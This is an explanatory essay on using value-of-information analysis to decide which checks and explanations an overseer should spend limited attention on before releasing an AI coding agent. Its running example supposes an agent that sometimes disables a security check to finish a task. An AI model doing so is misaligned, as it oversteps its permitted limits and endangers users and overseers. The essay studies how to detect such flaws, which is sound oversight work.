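# Choosing what to explain to overseers by the decision value of the information

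## The overseer's problem and what makes information worth having

Value-of-information analysis is a part of decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. It is a way to calculate whether it is worth finding out more before deciding, a question people usually settle by feel. Statisticians and economists worked out most of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and doctors, oil companies and engineers have since used it to decide which tests, surveys and inspections to pay for. People who supervise artificial intelligence now face the same question, because an AI system can produce far more work than anyone can read, and someone still has to decide what to do about it.

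The overseer is a person or team that must decide what to do about an AI system or its output, such as whether to release, hold back, approve or correct it. The overseer has an attention budget, meaning limited time and effort for inspecting and reading. A check is any inspection that yields information, such as running a test, reading a log or asking a colleague a question. A signal is whatever the overseer observes before deciding, including any explanation that comes with the result.

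### How scarce attention is

The best figures come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a colleague normally reads before they enter the shared code. By April 2026 the number of pull requests was about 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on roughly three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

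None of this demonstrates harm. The rate at which developers later undid changes stayed flat, and the share of pull requests covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. But these are coarse measures of quality, and the study is better evidence that attention ran short than that the code got worse.

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who supervise software agents mostly skim. They take the agent's plan as a stand-in for what it did, and passing tests as a stand-in for correct code. The paper presents these habits as necessary adaptations, which seems fair, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes records that are dense, long, quickly generated and scattered across components that can change or disappear. But some stand-ins are unreliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in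 which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks, and more of the same would probably not have helped, because they needed evidence that could distinguish a good result from a bad one.

The same survey shows how poorly headline accuracy predicts the amount of human review a system needs. Two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points needed humans to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability target.

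One response is to stop trying to read everything. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an independent agent should review what the coding agent writes, and that people should step in only when the reviewing agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. Someone must still set that threshold and choose what to show the person who steps in. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight at scale as a problem of allocating attention, and that description fits with or without an automated reviewer.

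### A release decision

Suppose a company has built an AI coding agent that writes and changes software for long stretches without supervision. The agent may have a serious flaw, such as sometimes disabling a security check to finish a task. The overseer has one afternoon left to investigate before deciding whether to release the agent or hold it. Releasing a sound agent is good for everyone, releasing a flawed one does harm, and holding a sound one wastes months of work.

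The overseer could spend the afternoon studying the agent's behaviours, by running it on chosen tasks or reading logs of past runs. The overseer could also study internal features, which are patterns in the model's computation that researchers can identify and connect with a concept or a kind of behaviour. A third option is to investigate uncertainties that studying the agent can't resolve, such as whether customers plan to give it access to live systems. Time spent on one option is unavailable for the others, so the overseer needs a common measure to compare them.

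### The basic definition

The measure is the value of information: the expected payoff of the best action after seeing a signal, minus the expected payoff of the best action without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, write it out for explanations of AI models, using the standard ingredients. There is a set of possible states of the world, *s* (the agent has the flaw or does not), and a set of actions, *a* (release or hold). A payoff *u(a, s)* scores each action in each state. The overseer starts with probabilities for the states, and the signal *v* is related to the states in some known way. Then

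$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big(\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big(u(a,s)\mid v\big)\Big) - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big(u(a,s)\big)$$

The second term is the expected payoff of the better action under the overseer's present beliefs. To calculate the first term, the overseer revises the probabilities for each possible result of the check and finds the expected payoff of the best action under those revised probabilities. The first term is the average of these payoffs, weighted by how likely each result is. The overseer has to average over the results because they must choose the check before knowing what it will show.

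An ideal decision-maker is an imagined agent who does all this without error. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule (scaling the probability of each state by how well that state predicted what was seen) and then picks the best action. Nobody with the same signals can do better on average, so the formula gives an upper bound on what a real overseer could gain.

A signal that can never change the action is therefore worth nothing. Suppose releasing is the best choice now and would remain the best choice after every possible result. Then the first term is the expected payoff of releasing, averaged over the results. This average equals the expected payoff of releasing under present beliefs, which is the second term, so the difference is zero.

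A medical example from Guo and colleagues illustrates this. A doctor must decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and leaving the patient alone scores some fixed amount in between, say 0.5. The ideal doctor therefore does the biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above one half. Now suppose the doctor starts with a probability of 80% and can order one of two tests (the figures from here on are invented). A scan would move the probability to either 60% or 100%, with equal chances. The doctor would do the biopsy either way, so the scan is worth zero. A blood test would move the probability to 85% eight times in nine and to 40% the ninth time. At 40%, the doctor cancels the biopsy and scores 0.5, whereas going ahead would score 0.4 on average. A gain of 0.1 one time in nine makes the blood test worth about 0.011, which is more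 than the scan even though the blood test usually doesn't change the decision.

The rule applies only to actions the overseer can take. If a contract has fixed the release date and nobody can move it, even a perfect test for the flaw is worth nothing to the release decision. The list of actions also matters as much as the list of checks. Adding a third option, such as releasing the agent without permission to touch security settings, may make a log review worth an hour even if the review could never have justified a full hold.

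### Surprise, uncertainty, faithfulness and liking

People who choose what to show an overseer often go by something other than decision value, such as surprise. An overseer who discovers that the coding agent writes its private notes in a mixture of three languages will want to tell somebody. The discovery is worth following up if it suggests that the overseer's picture of the agent is wrong, but its value depends on that and on what the overseer might do about it. A test that is equally likely to pass or fail won't surprise anyone much either way, yet its result may decide whether the agent is released.

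Reducing uncertainty is a more serious alternative, and expected information gain measures it. This is the expected fall in uncertainty from an observation, whether or not any decision depends on it. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The doctor's worthless scan removes about 0.24 bits and the useful blood test about 0.07, so someone who ranked the tests by information gain would order the scan.

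The two ideas are closer than they look, though. One can measure the doctor's uncertainty as the payoff the doctor would expect if the patient's true condition were known, minus the payoff the doctor can expect now. The expected fall in this difference is exactly the value of information. So the complaint against entropy is only that it counts every shift in belief, including those that leave the doctor's best action unchanged.

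Guo and colleagues find that faithfulness, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects the model's actual workings, is among the standards researchers use most often. They object that such standards are only weakly connected to what people use explanations for. A perfectly faithful account of how the coding agent names variables would give the overseer no information about the flaw, while a crude alarm that goes off somewhat more often for flawed agents might give enough. Faithfulness still matters, because an overseer who believes an unfaithful explanation may well release the wrong agent. That harm can be counted in the formula because it comes from the overseer's decision.

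Whether readers like an explanation, or say they understand it, is a poor guide to whether it helped them. The 36 people who were confident while missing silent defects illustrate the risk. A designer still can't ignore liking, because it may decide whether an overseer reads the explanation at all.

### Where the theory comes from

The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for *everybody*, whatever they have to decide. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used "experiment" to cover any procedure whose results depend on the state of the world. He adopted a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any level of risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. He related this to a more concrete condition called sufficiency.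 The first experiment is sufficient for the second if adding random noise to the first's results can imitate the second's, without looking at the world again. Economists call this imitation a garbling.

Blackwell proved that sufficiency always makes an experiment more informative, but he could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof without that restriction. DeGroot (1962) later related the comparison to uncertainty. QuantEcon's teaching page, *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, explains in modern terms that one signal is more informative than another exactly when it lowers expected uncertainty at least as much under *every* concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is only one such measure,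 so lowering expected entropy more is not enough to show that a signal is more informative.

The theorem helps an overseer compare two sources of information when one is a garbling of the other. A summary that a program writes from a log alone is a garbling of the log, so an ideal decision-maker would not prefer the summary for any decision. But most pairs of checks aren't related this way. A log review might catch flaws that a test suite misses but also raise more false alarms, in which case quite possibly neither is a garbling of the other. The overseer then has to look at the particular decision, because which check is better depends on how bad a missed flaw is compared with a needless hold.

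The other half of the history concerns the value of information for a particular decision. In 1959, Robert Schlaifer measured this value as an expected gain in money. In 1961, Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer defined it as the expected increase in utility, which can also express dislike of risk, and the formula above follows their definition. Ronald Howard, in a 1966 paper on information value theory, defined it as the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn the answer.

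The expected increase in utility and the buying price rank information the same way for someone indifferent to risk, but they can disagree for others. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example of two departments in one organisation that share the same aversion to risk and face separate gambles. For risk tolerances from $2,200 to $4,850, the first department's information has the higher expected increase in utility, but the second's has the higher buying price. The paper proves that the two rankings are guaranteed to agree across departments only if the organisation is indifferent to risk. A company that asks several release teams to report what their checks are worth, and then funds the highest, should therefore specify which measure to report.

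### Why free information can still do harm

An ideal decision-maker is never worse off, on average, for looking at a free signal. This is because they can still take the action they would have chosen without it, so choosing again in light of the signal does at least as well on average. Janina Hosiasson had a version of this result in 1931, and I. J. Good's 1967 paper became the standard reference.

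The result can fail in games, where other people react to the fact that someone is informed. For example, if developers know which logs the overseer reads, they may change what goes into those logs. The result can also fail for people who can't attach definite probabilities to what a signal means. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that the value of information may then be negative, depending on the person's attitude to the ambiguity.

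For a working overseer, a more ordinary condition fails first, because reading always takes time. Suppose someone attaches a forty-page automatic report to the coding agent's file, at no charge, and one sentence on page 31 bears on the flaw. An ideal decision-maker would use that sentence and ignore the rest. A person can't know what to ignore before reading it, so the report may use up the hour that would have gone to a log review, which might have changed the decision. The overseer should therefore compare net value, which is the value of information minus what it takes to get and read it, including the checks the overseer no longer has time to make. Net value can be well below zero even when the value of information isn't, and it can be lower still if the overseer draws the wrong conclusion from the report.

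The same limits are why anyone needs explanations. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from a model's inputs and its output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, since it is a garbling of that information. An explanation is useful only to a reader who can't extract everything from the raw material unaided. Every real overseer is such a reader, so the worth of an explanation depends on what a particular overseer would otherwise have missed in the time available.

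## Writing down the decision and valuing each possible check

To apply the definition in the last section, the overseer has to write down the available actions, the states of the world that matter, a payoff for each action in each state, and a probability for each state. The overseer then finds the probability at which the best action changes, and works out how often each check would move their estimate past that point and how much they would gain when it did. The example is again the decision to release the coding agent, with invented figures small enough to check by hand.

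### The four lists

The overseer can release the agent or hold it. The agent is either sound or seriously flawed, and the overseer puts the chance of a flaw at 6%.

| | Agent is sound (94%) | Agent is flawed (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −90 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

The size of a point is arbitrary, but the overseer has to measure every gain and loss, including reviewers' time, in the same unit. Here one point is a tenth of what the company gains from releasing a sound agent. Adding the same amount to every payoff would not change the best action, so the overseer can set the payoff of holding to 0. The months of work wasted by holding a sound agent then appear as the 10 points the company fails to gain.

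Few people can say offhand that one outcome is nine times as bad as another is good. They can more easily say how likely a flaw would have to be before they would rather hold the agent. An answer of 10% implies a ratio of nine to one, as the next calculation shows.

The last section's rule that only available actions count also applies to repairs. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a firm that monitors a deployed agent and repairs it. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed the repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no gross value, so its net value is minus its cost. Findings are also worthless if repairs are free and the engineers can make all of them, because they would fix everything anyway. If the firm can make only one of two possible repairs, knowing which fault is worse is worth the difference between them. These results are about the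 model, and Zhang and Esposito did not estimate them from data.

The 6% might come from experience, for example if three of the company's last fifty comparable agents turned out to have a serious flaw. That is weak evidence, and the list of states covers only failures that somebody has thought of.

For each check, the overseer also needs its sensitivity, the share of flawed agents it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound agents it clears. The overseer can estimate both by running the check on agents known to be flawed and agents known to be sound. The estimates apply only to the reviewer and period they came from. In 2,611 scored recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews, Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The agent's reliability also changed between logged updates. They estimate, though they call the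 estimate imprecise, that an evaluation about five weeks old leaves as much uncertainty as the largest change they saw from any update.

### Where the best action changes

If *p* is the probability of a flaw, releasing the agent has an expected payoff of

$$10(1-p) - 90p = 10 - 100p$$

At 6% this is 4 points, which beats the 0 from holding, so the overseer should release the agent if there is no time for any check. The payoff falls to zero at *p* = 10%, and above that the overseer should hold. In general, if releasing a sound agent gains *B* and releasing a flawed one costs *H*, the action threshold is

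$$p^{*} = \frac{B}{B+H}$$

The threshold gives an overseer a quick way to rule out checks that can't change the decision on their own. An alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by the check's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. Raising the probability of a flaw from 6% to 10% requires multiplying the odds by about 1.74, so an alarm from a single check can change this decision only if flawed agents trigger it at least that many times as often as sound ones do. A check that falls short of this may still be useful in combination with others.

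### Perfect information sets the ceiling

Before valuing any real check, it helps to ask what an infallible one would be worth. The expected value of perfect information is the expected payoff of choosing after learning the true state, minus the expected payoff of choosing now:

$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big(\max_{a}\, u(a,s)\Big) - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big(u(a,s)\big)$$

An overseer who knew whether the agent was flawed would release it 94% of the time, for 10 points, and hold it otherwise. That averages 9.4 points, compared with 4 now, so perfect information is worth 5.4 points. This equals the 6% chance of a flaw multiplied by the 90 points of harm avoided.

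Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, describe this figure as an upper bound on the expected gain from any new information. A review that would subtract 8 points is therefore not worth doing, however good it is. But a high upper bound doesn't justify a particular check, because that check may yield much less. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies deciding which AI trials to fund, calls for a separate estimate of what a company could learn from the specific experiment. Its example is a shadow run, which reveals the system's errors but not the value it would add in use, so it is worth zero on the question of value. A company may still fund the run to learn about the errors, but under the framework it must state that reason.

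### One unknown at a time

A state usually bundles several unknowns together, and a check may concern only one of them. The expected value of partial perfect information is what the overseer would gain by learning one unknown exactly while staying uncertain about the rest. If *φ* stands for that unknown,

$$\text{EVPPI}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\Big(\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big(u(a,s)\mid \varphi\big)\Big) - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big(u(a,s)\big)$$

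Suppose the harm of 90 is an average over two equally likely cases. A flawed agent would do 170 points of harm if customers give it access to live systems, and 10 if they don't. An overseer who learned that customers would give access should hold the agent, because releasing it would be worth 9.4 − 10.2, or −0.8 points. If the overseer learned that they wouldn't, releasing it would be worth 8.8. Holding is worth 0, so the expected value with this information is half of 8.8, or 4.4. Releasing without the information is worth 4.0, so the information adds 0.4 points.

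Learning whether the agent is flawed is worth 5.4, as before. Learning both things is also worth 5.4, because an overseer who knows whether the agent is flawed doesn't need the answer about access. The values of separate unknowns therefore don't add up to the value of knowing everything. The value of each unknown is the most that any data about it alone could be worth. If asking customers takes a full point's worth of staff time, it isn't worth doing for this decision alone, however clear their answers would be.

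### What an imperfect check is worth

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the last section's value of information for a real check, whose result *y* is only evidence about the state. Its formula is the one just given, with *y* in place of *φ*. Suppose the overseer can run a suite of tests that tempt the agent to disable security checks. The suite catches 80% of flawed agents and clears 90% of sound ones. In 1,000 agents like this one, it would produce these results:

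| | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a flaw after this result | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite raises an alarm | 48 | 94 | 34% | Hold |
| Suite clears the agent | 12 | 846 | 1.4% | Release |

Holding an agent after an alarm scores zero. Releasing agents after a clear result gains 8,460 points from the sound ones and loses 1,080 on the flawed ones the suite misses, for a total of 7,380 points over the thousand agents, or 7.38 per agent. The overseer can expect 4 points per agent without the suite, so the suite adds 3.38. If running it and reading its results takes reviewer time worth 2 points per agent, the net value is 1.38 and the suite is worth running.

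When an agent raises an alarm, holding it is clearly right because the 34% chance that it is unsound is far above the 10% threshold. An overseer may still be tempted to let it through, since about two thirds of the agents that raise an alarm are sound.

### Estimating the values by simulation

Real decisions usually involve many uncertain quantities, such as how often a flaw appears, how many customers it affects and what an incident costs, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity from its probability distribution, calculates the payoff of each action, and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a table of payoffs with a row for each draw and a column for each action. To estimate the value of perfect information, the analyst averages the highest payoff in each row and subtracts the highest column average.

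The value of partial information is harder to calculate because the overseer will learn one unknown and must still average over the others. The direct method nests one simulation inside another. It fixes the unknown at some value, draws all the others many times, finds the action with the best average, then repeats with a new value. A thousand values with a thousand inner draws each require a million runs of the model. Using too few inner draws overstates the value of the information, because the action with the highest estimated average is often one whose average chance has inflated.

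Jackson and colleagues extend a method by Strong, Oakley and Brennan that takes less computation and reuses the original table. Each payoff in the table equals the action's expected payoff given the unknown, plus noise from everything else, which averages to zero. Regressing each action's payoffs on the unknown (fitting a curve through the points) removes most of that noise, so the fitted value in each row estimates the payoff the overseer would expect from that action after learning the unknown. The analyst takes the highest fitted value in each row, averages these, and subtracts the best column average as before. Analysts don't know the curve's shape beforehand, so they use flexible regressions that don't assume one.

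The same method works for an imperfect check. For each row, the computer also simulates the check's result and reduces it to a short summary, such as the number of failures in 200 test runs. It then regresses each action's value on that summary across all rows. When a check has only two possible results, this amounts to averaging within two groups. Of 100,000 simulated agents, about 14,200 would raise an alarm, and releasing them would lose an average of 23.8 points each. Releasing the other 85,800 would gain an average of 8.6 points each. Holding the first group and releasing the second again gives 7.38 points per agent.

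The simulated results should have the same faults as the real ones. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) applies the regression method to studies that will lose some of their data, and *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) applies it to studies in which an outside factor distorts the comparison. If an overseer's logs have gaps, the simulated logs should have gaps too.

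### Where information gain misleads

The release case also shows how much expected information gain can differ from decision value. Suppose the overseer could find out whether a rival will launch a similar product this month. Both answers are equally likely, so finding out provides one bit of information. The answer would raise or lower the value of releasing the agent by one point, whether or not the agent is flawed. Releasing would then be worth either 5 or 3 points, which is better than holding in both cases, so the answer is worth nothing to this decision.

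| What the overseer would learn | Information gain (bits) | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rival launches this month | 1.00 | 0 |
| Whether customers will give access to live systems | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| Whether the agent is flawed | 0.33 | 5.4 |
| The result of the test suite | 0.11 | 3.38 |

The overseer's uncertainty about the flaw is only a third of a bit because they already think it unlikely. Rare and serious failures generally involve little uncertainty by this measure, but account for most of what the overseer stands to lose.

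Information gain would put the last two rows in the right order if the overseer counted only information about the flaw and ignored the rival. But it would then give no credit to the question about access, even though the answer is worth 0.4. To know which unknowns to count, and how heavily, the overseer would have to work out how each affects the decision, which is most of the decision analysis.

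Information gain is the right measure for some jobs. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that it equals the value of information for someone who must report a probability and whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. A research team is in roughly that position when it publishes an estimate of how common a flaw is without knowing who will use it. *Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who introduced the measure in 1956 for experiments whose goal "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", whereas an overseer with a release date needs to reach a decision.

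### Choosing several checks together

With a whole afternoon, the overseer may have time for several checks. Choosing them by their individual values can waste time on overlapping checks, because a second test suite that catches the same flaws as the first adds almost nothing. It can also rule out checks that would be valuable together.

Suppose a quick log review catches half of flawed agents and clears 70% of sound ones. An alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 6% to 9.6%, just below the threshold for holding the agent. The overseer would release the agent whatever the review showed, so the review is worth 0. If two reviewers each do a quick review, their results may be independent in the sense that, once we know whether an agent is flawed, one reviewer's result doesn't help predict the other's. In that case, two alarms raise the chance of a flaw to 15%, and the overseer should hold the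 agent. Among 1,000 agents, this would stop 15 flawed ones, saving 1,350 points, and about 85 sound ones, losing 846. Together, the two reviews are therefore worth about 0.50 points per agent.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give a similar example. Someone has to label an item as one of two equally likely types. A correct label scores 1, a wrong one scores −3, and leaving the item unlabelled scores 0. Two noisy observations are each right three times in four. After one observation, labelling has an expected score of exactly 0, so one observation alone is worthless. If both observations agree, the label they support is right nine times in ten, and the pair is worth 6/16. Krause and Guestrin explain that people may need several observations to convince themselves to change their action.

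In a more extreme case, two checks are informative only together. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a state that depends on whether two random bits differ. Similarly, suppose an agent fails exactly when two of its components come from different versions, and each component is equally likely to be either version. Checking only one component gives no information about whether the agent will fail, but checking both settles it.

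Greedy selection is the usual improvement on a simple ranking. The overseer picks the most valuable check, then the one that adds the most to it, and so on until time runs out. This handles overlap, because a check that repeats one already picked scores low in the next round. It still misses the two quick reviews, because both score 0 in the first round.

There is a guarantee for greedy selection when the value of a set of checks is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. If *f(A)* is the value of a set *A*, and *B* is any larger set that contains *A*, then adding a further check *x* must satisfy

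$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B)$$

Krause and Guestrin cite a result by Nemhauser and colleagues that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of the best set if value is submodular and adding a check never lowers it. The second condition holds for an ideal decision-maker when the checks are free. But decision value often isn't submodular, because it can stay at zero until the evidence is strong enough to cross the action threshold. For example, the second quick review adds 0.50 to the first but adds nothing on its own.

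It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Guo, Wu and colleagues did not see signals complement one another in this way in the human-AI tasks they examined. Complementary signals are probably more common when the overseer has a well-supported default, such as releasing an agent that is 94% likely to be sound, and no single weak check can overturn it.

Researchers have tried to recover the guarantee by giving greedy selection a different target. Information gain isn't always submodular either, but *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that it is when the checks are suitably independent given the state. The greedy set is then nearly the best one for reducing uncertainty, but this doesn't solve the problem of the rival's launch. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) uses a target closer to the decision. It tracks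 groups of possible states that call for different actions and that the evidence has not yet told apart. A test can only remove such groups, and the expected gain from any given test never rises as evidence comes in. This property, called adaptive submodularity, makes greedy testing competitive with the best possible strategy. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) describes a version for tests that take different amounts of effort, which picks the test with the most gain per unit of effort. These guarantees concern the effort needed to make the right action clear, so they are less useful to an overseer who has to stop at a fixed time.

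For a short list, the overseer can avoid the problem by trying every combination of checks. A dozen checks with two results each make 4,096 possible sets and about 531,000 ways to pair a set with its results, which a computer can evaluate quickly. Trying every combination isn't feasible with hundreds of checks. Krause and Guestrin prove that computing the exact value of a set belongs to a class of very hard counting problems, even when the checks are independent given the state. For long lists, it seems sensible to make a shortlist with a greedy method and then value the combinations on it directly.

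The overseer also needn't commit to both quick reviews at the start. The second can change the decision only if the first raises an alarm, which happens 31% of the time. If the effort of each review counts as a loss of 0.2 points, doing both regardless leaves a net value of about 0.10. Doing the second only after an alarm cuts the average loss to 0.26 and leaves about 0.24. An overseer who required each review to be worth more than 0.2 points on its own would not do even the first.

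### When a fixed rule makes the decision

All these values assume that the overseer takes the best action after every result. Companies often fix the response in advance, such as by holding back any agent that raises an alarm. Under that policy, a single quick review is worth −0.12 points even before counting the resources it uses, because the company holds back 282 sound agents in every thousand to stop 30 flawed ones. Two reviews are worth −0.74 points, because the second adds false alarms that the company must also act on.

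Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, prove that more information can hurt whenever someone else's rule, or one's own earlier commitment, determines which action follows from the data. Their examples include a regulator that applies a set test to a drug trial and a legal duty to respond to a safety inspection in a particular way. They also show that more information is always safe if and only if the expected loss from following the rule is a concave function of the belief the evidence would support. Concavity means that the loss at the average of two beliefs is never lower than the average of their separate losses. Choosing the best action at each belief always meets this condition, but a crude policy may not.

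An overseer should therefore value checks under the rule that will actually apply. If nobody knows which rule that is, Iqbal and Rainforth suggest averaging over the plausible ones or planning for the worst of them. If the company can still change its policy, doing so may be worth more than adding any new check. Requiring two alarms before a hold would turn the pair of quick reviews from a loss of 0.74 into a gain of 0.50.

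### When the probabilities are guesses

The figure of 6% is based on three flawed agents out of fifty, and another overseer might say 3% or 20%. If the overseer is willing to average the competing guesses, only the average matters here. An equal-weight average of 2% and 10% gives the same best action and the same value for the test suite as a 6% that everyone accepts. If the overseer can't defend any way of averaging, they can examine how the conclusion changes over the range.

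| Chance of a flaw | Best action without a check | Value of perfect information | Value of the test suite | Net value after 2 points of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0.9 | 0 | −2 |
| 3% | Release | 2.7 | 1.19 | −0.81 |
| 6% | Release | 5.4 | 3.38 | 1.38 |
| 10% | Either | 9.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 20% | Hold | 8.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | Hold | 6.0 | 0 | −2 |

The suite is worth running if the chance of a flaw is between about 4% and 26%. Colleagues who put the chance at 6% and 20% disagree about what to do today, but they should agree to run the suite. The colleague who puts it at 3% disagrees with both of them about whether to run it.

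The value of perfect information peaks at the threshold, where the two actions are equally good, so an analyst who tries only the extremes will miss the peak. If the probability ranges from 2% to 20%, perfect information is worth 1.8 at one end and 8 at the other, but 9 at the threshold between them. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) shows the same thing in a standard model of treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy. Different defensible sources of evidence gave twelve sets of probabilities. Perfect information was worth £329 per patient under the reference set and at most £349 under any single set. Allowing every mixture of the twelve gave a range from £84 to £514, and the highest value came from a mixture at which the two treatments tied.

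Iskandar suggests comparing the whole range with the minimum value that would justify the research. The value of perfect information would exceed a threshold of £50 per patient under every admissible set of probabilities, and a threshold of £800 under none. Whether it would exceed £250 depends on which probabilities one believes, which the reference figure alone would not show.

A cautious overseer might instead choose the action with the best worst case. Over the range from 2% to 20%, this overseer would hold the agent, because releasing it could have an expected payoff as low as −10. The suite would then be worth 3.6, since releasing after a clear result has an expected payoff of at least 3.6 anywhere in the range. Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information under this rule can lie above the entire range of ordinary values. An overseer should therefore not read a value from this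 rule as the top of that range, and should choose which rule to use before seeing the numbers.

The check's accuracy is usually a guess too. In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input at a time and watches the result. With everything else as before, the suite is worth its 2 points if it catches more than about 54% of flaws, or if it clears more than about 75% of sound agents. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes a common way to display such results, the tornado plot, in which a bar for each input shows how far the answer moves. It cautions that holding the other inputs at their best estimates ignores the uncertainty about them. For example, the suite is still worth its 2 points if either the chance of a flaw is 4.5% or the suite catches only 60% of flaws, with the other input unchanged,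 but if both are true it is worth less than 1.5 points.

### When people dispute the payoffs

Disputes about payoffs may be harder to settle, because they can reflect what people care about as well as what they know. The product team might put the harm of releasing a flawed agent at 60 points and the security team at 300. The suite is worth running for any harm between about 61 and 538, so the security team should want it and the product team should be almost indifferent. They can run it without first agreeing on a figure. Without the suite, they would need one to decide whether to release the agent, because holding it is better if the harm is above about 157.

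Sometimes the dispute affects which check to run. Suppose a stricter suite catches 95% of flawed agents but clears only 70% of sound ones. The original suite is worth more if the harm is below about 209 points, and the stricter one is worth more above that. The product team and the security team would then choose different suites, and each would be right given its own payoffs. A third suite that catches 70% of flawed agents and clears 85% of sound ones is never better than the original, so the teams can drop it without discussing payoffs.

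In effect, this applies Blackwell's comparison from the last section to particular checks. With two states, an analyst can compare signals across all payoff functions without testing each function. Guo and colleagues explain in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that any payoff function with two states breaks down into simple ones, each with a single belief at which the decision-maker switches action. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every such threshold, it is worth at least as much for every payoff function. In practice, an analyst can try thresholds at intervals of one percentage point and see whether the ranking ever reverses.

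Guo and colleagues also propose scoring a signal by its lowest value over all thresholds. For any check that always leaves some doubt, this minimum is zero, because no result could change the decision at the most extreme thresholds. The score becomes useful when the overseer limits it to thresholds that somebody involved would defend. For the two teams here, with harms of 60 and 300, those thresholds run from about 14% down to about 3%. Across that range, the original suite is worth at least 1.94 points and the stricter suite at least 0.60, so a company that wants to protect against the worst case should run the original.

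## What medicine shows about choosing tests and research by their value

For decades, doctors have used the calculations in the last section to decide whether a test is worth ordering for a patient, and agencies that pay for research have used them to decide which studies to fund. Their experience is the best available evidence of what happens when busy people try to apply the theory.

### The range in which a test is worth doing

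A doctor who suspects a disease can leave the patient alone, treat straight away, or order a test and decide based on the result. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that the right choice depends on how the probability of disease compares with two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not make treatment worthwhile. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would not justify leaving the patient alone. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, and that range is narrower if the test is expensive or risky.

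The release decision has the same structure, with holding the agent in the place of treatment. Below the 10% action threshold, the test suite can help only by stopping flawed agents, and above it only by letting sound ones through. Each end of the testing range is the probability at which this gain equals the cost of the suite. Adapted from Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, the formulas are

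$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{(1-Sp)\,B + c}{(1-Sp)\,B + Se\,H} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{Sp\,B - c}{Sp\,B + (1-Se)\,H}$$

Here *Se* (80%) and *Sp* (90%) are the suite's sensitivity and specificity, *c* is its cost, and *B* (10 points) and *H* (90 points) are the gain and harm from the last section.

If the suite is free, the thresholds are 1/73 and 9/27, or about 1.4% and 33%. An overseer who starts at 1.4% and sees an alarm ends up at 10%, and so does one who starts at 33% and sees a clear result. No result can change the decision if the overseer starts outside these thresholds. A cost of 2 points narrows the range to the 4% to 26% in the last section. At a cost of 6.3 points the two thresholds meet at 10%, and a suite that cost more would not be worth running whatever the overseer believed about the agent.

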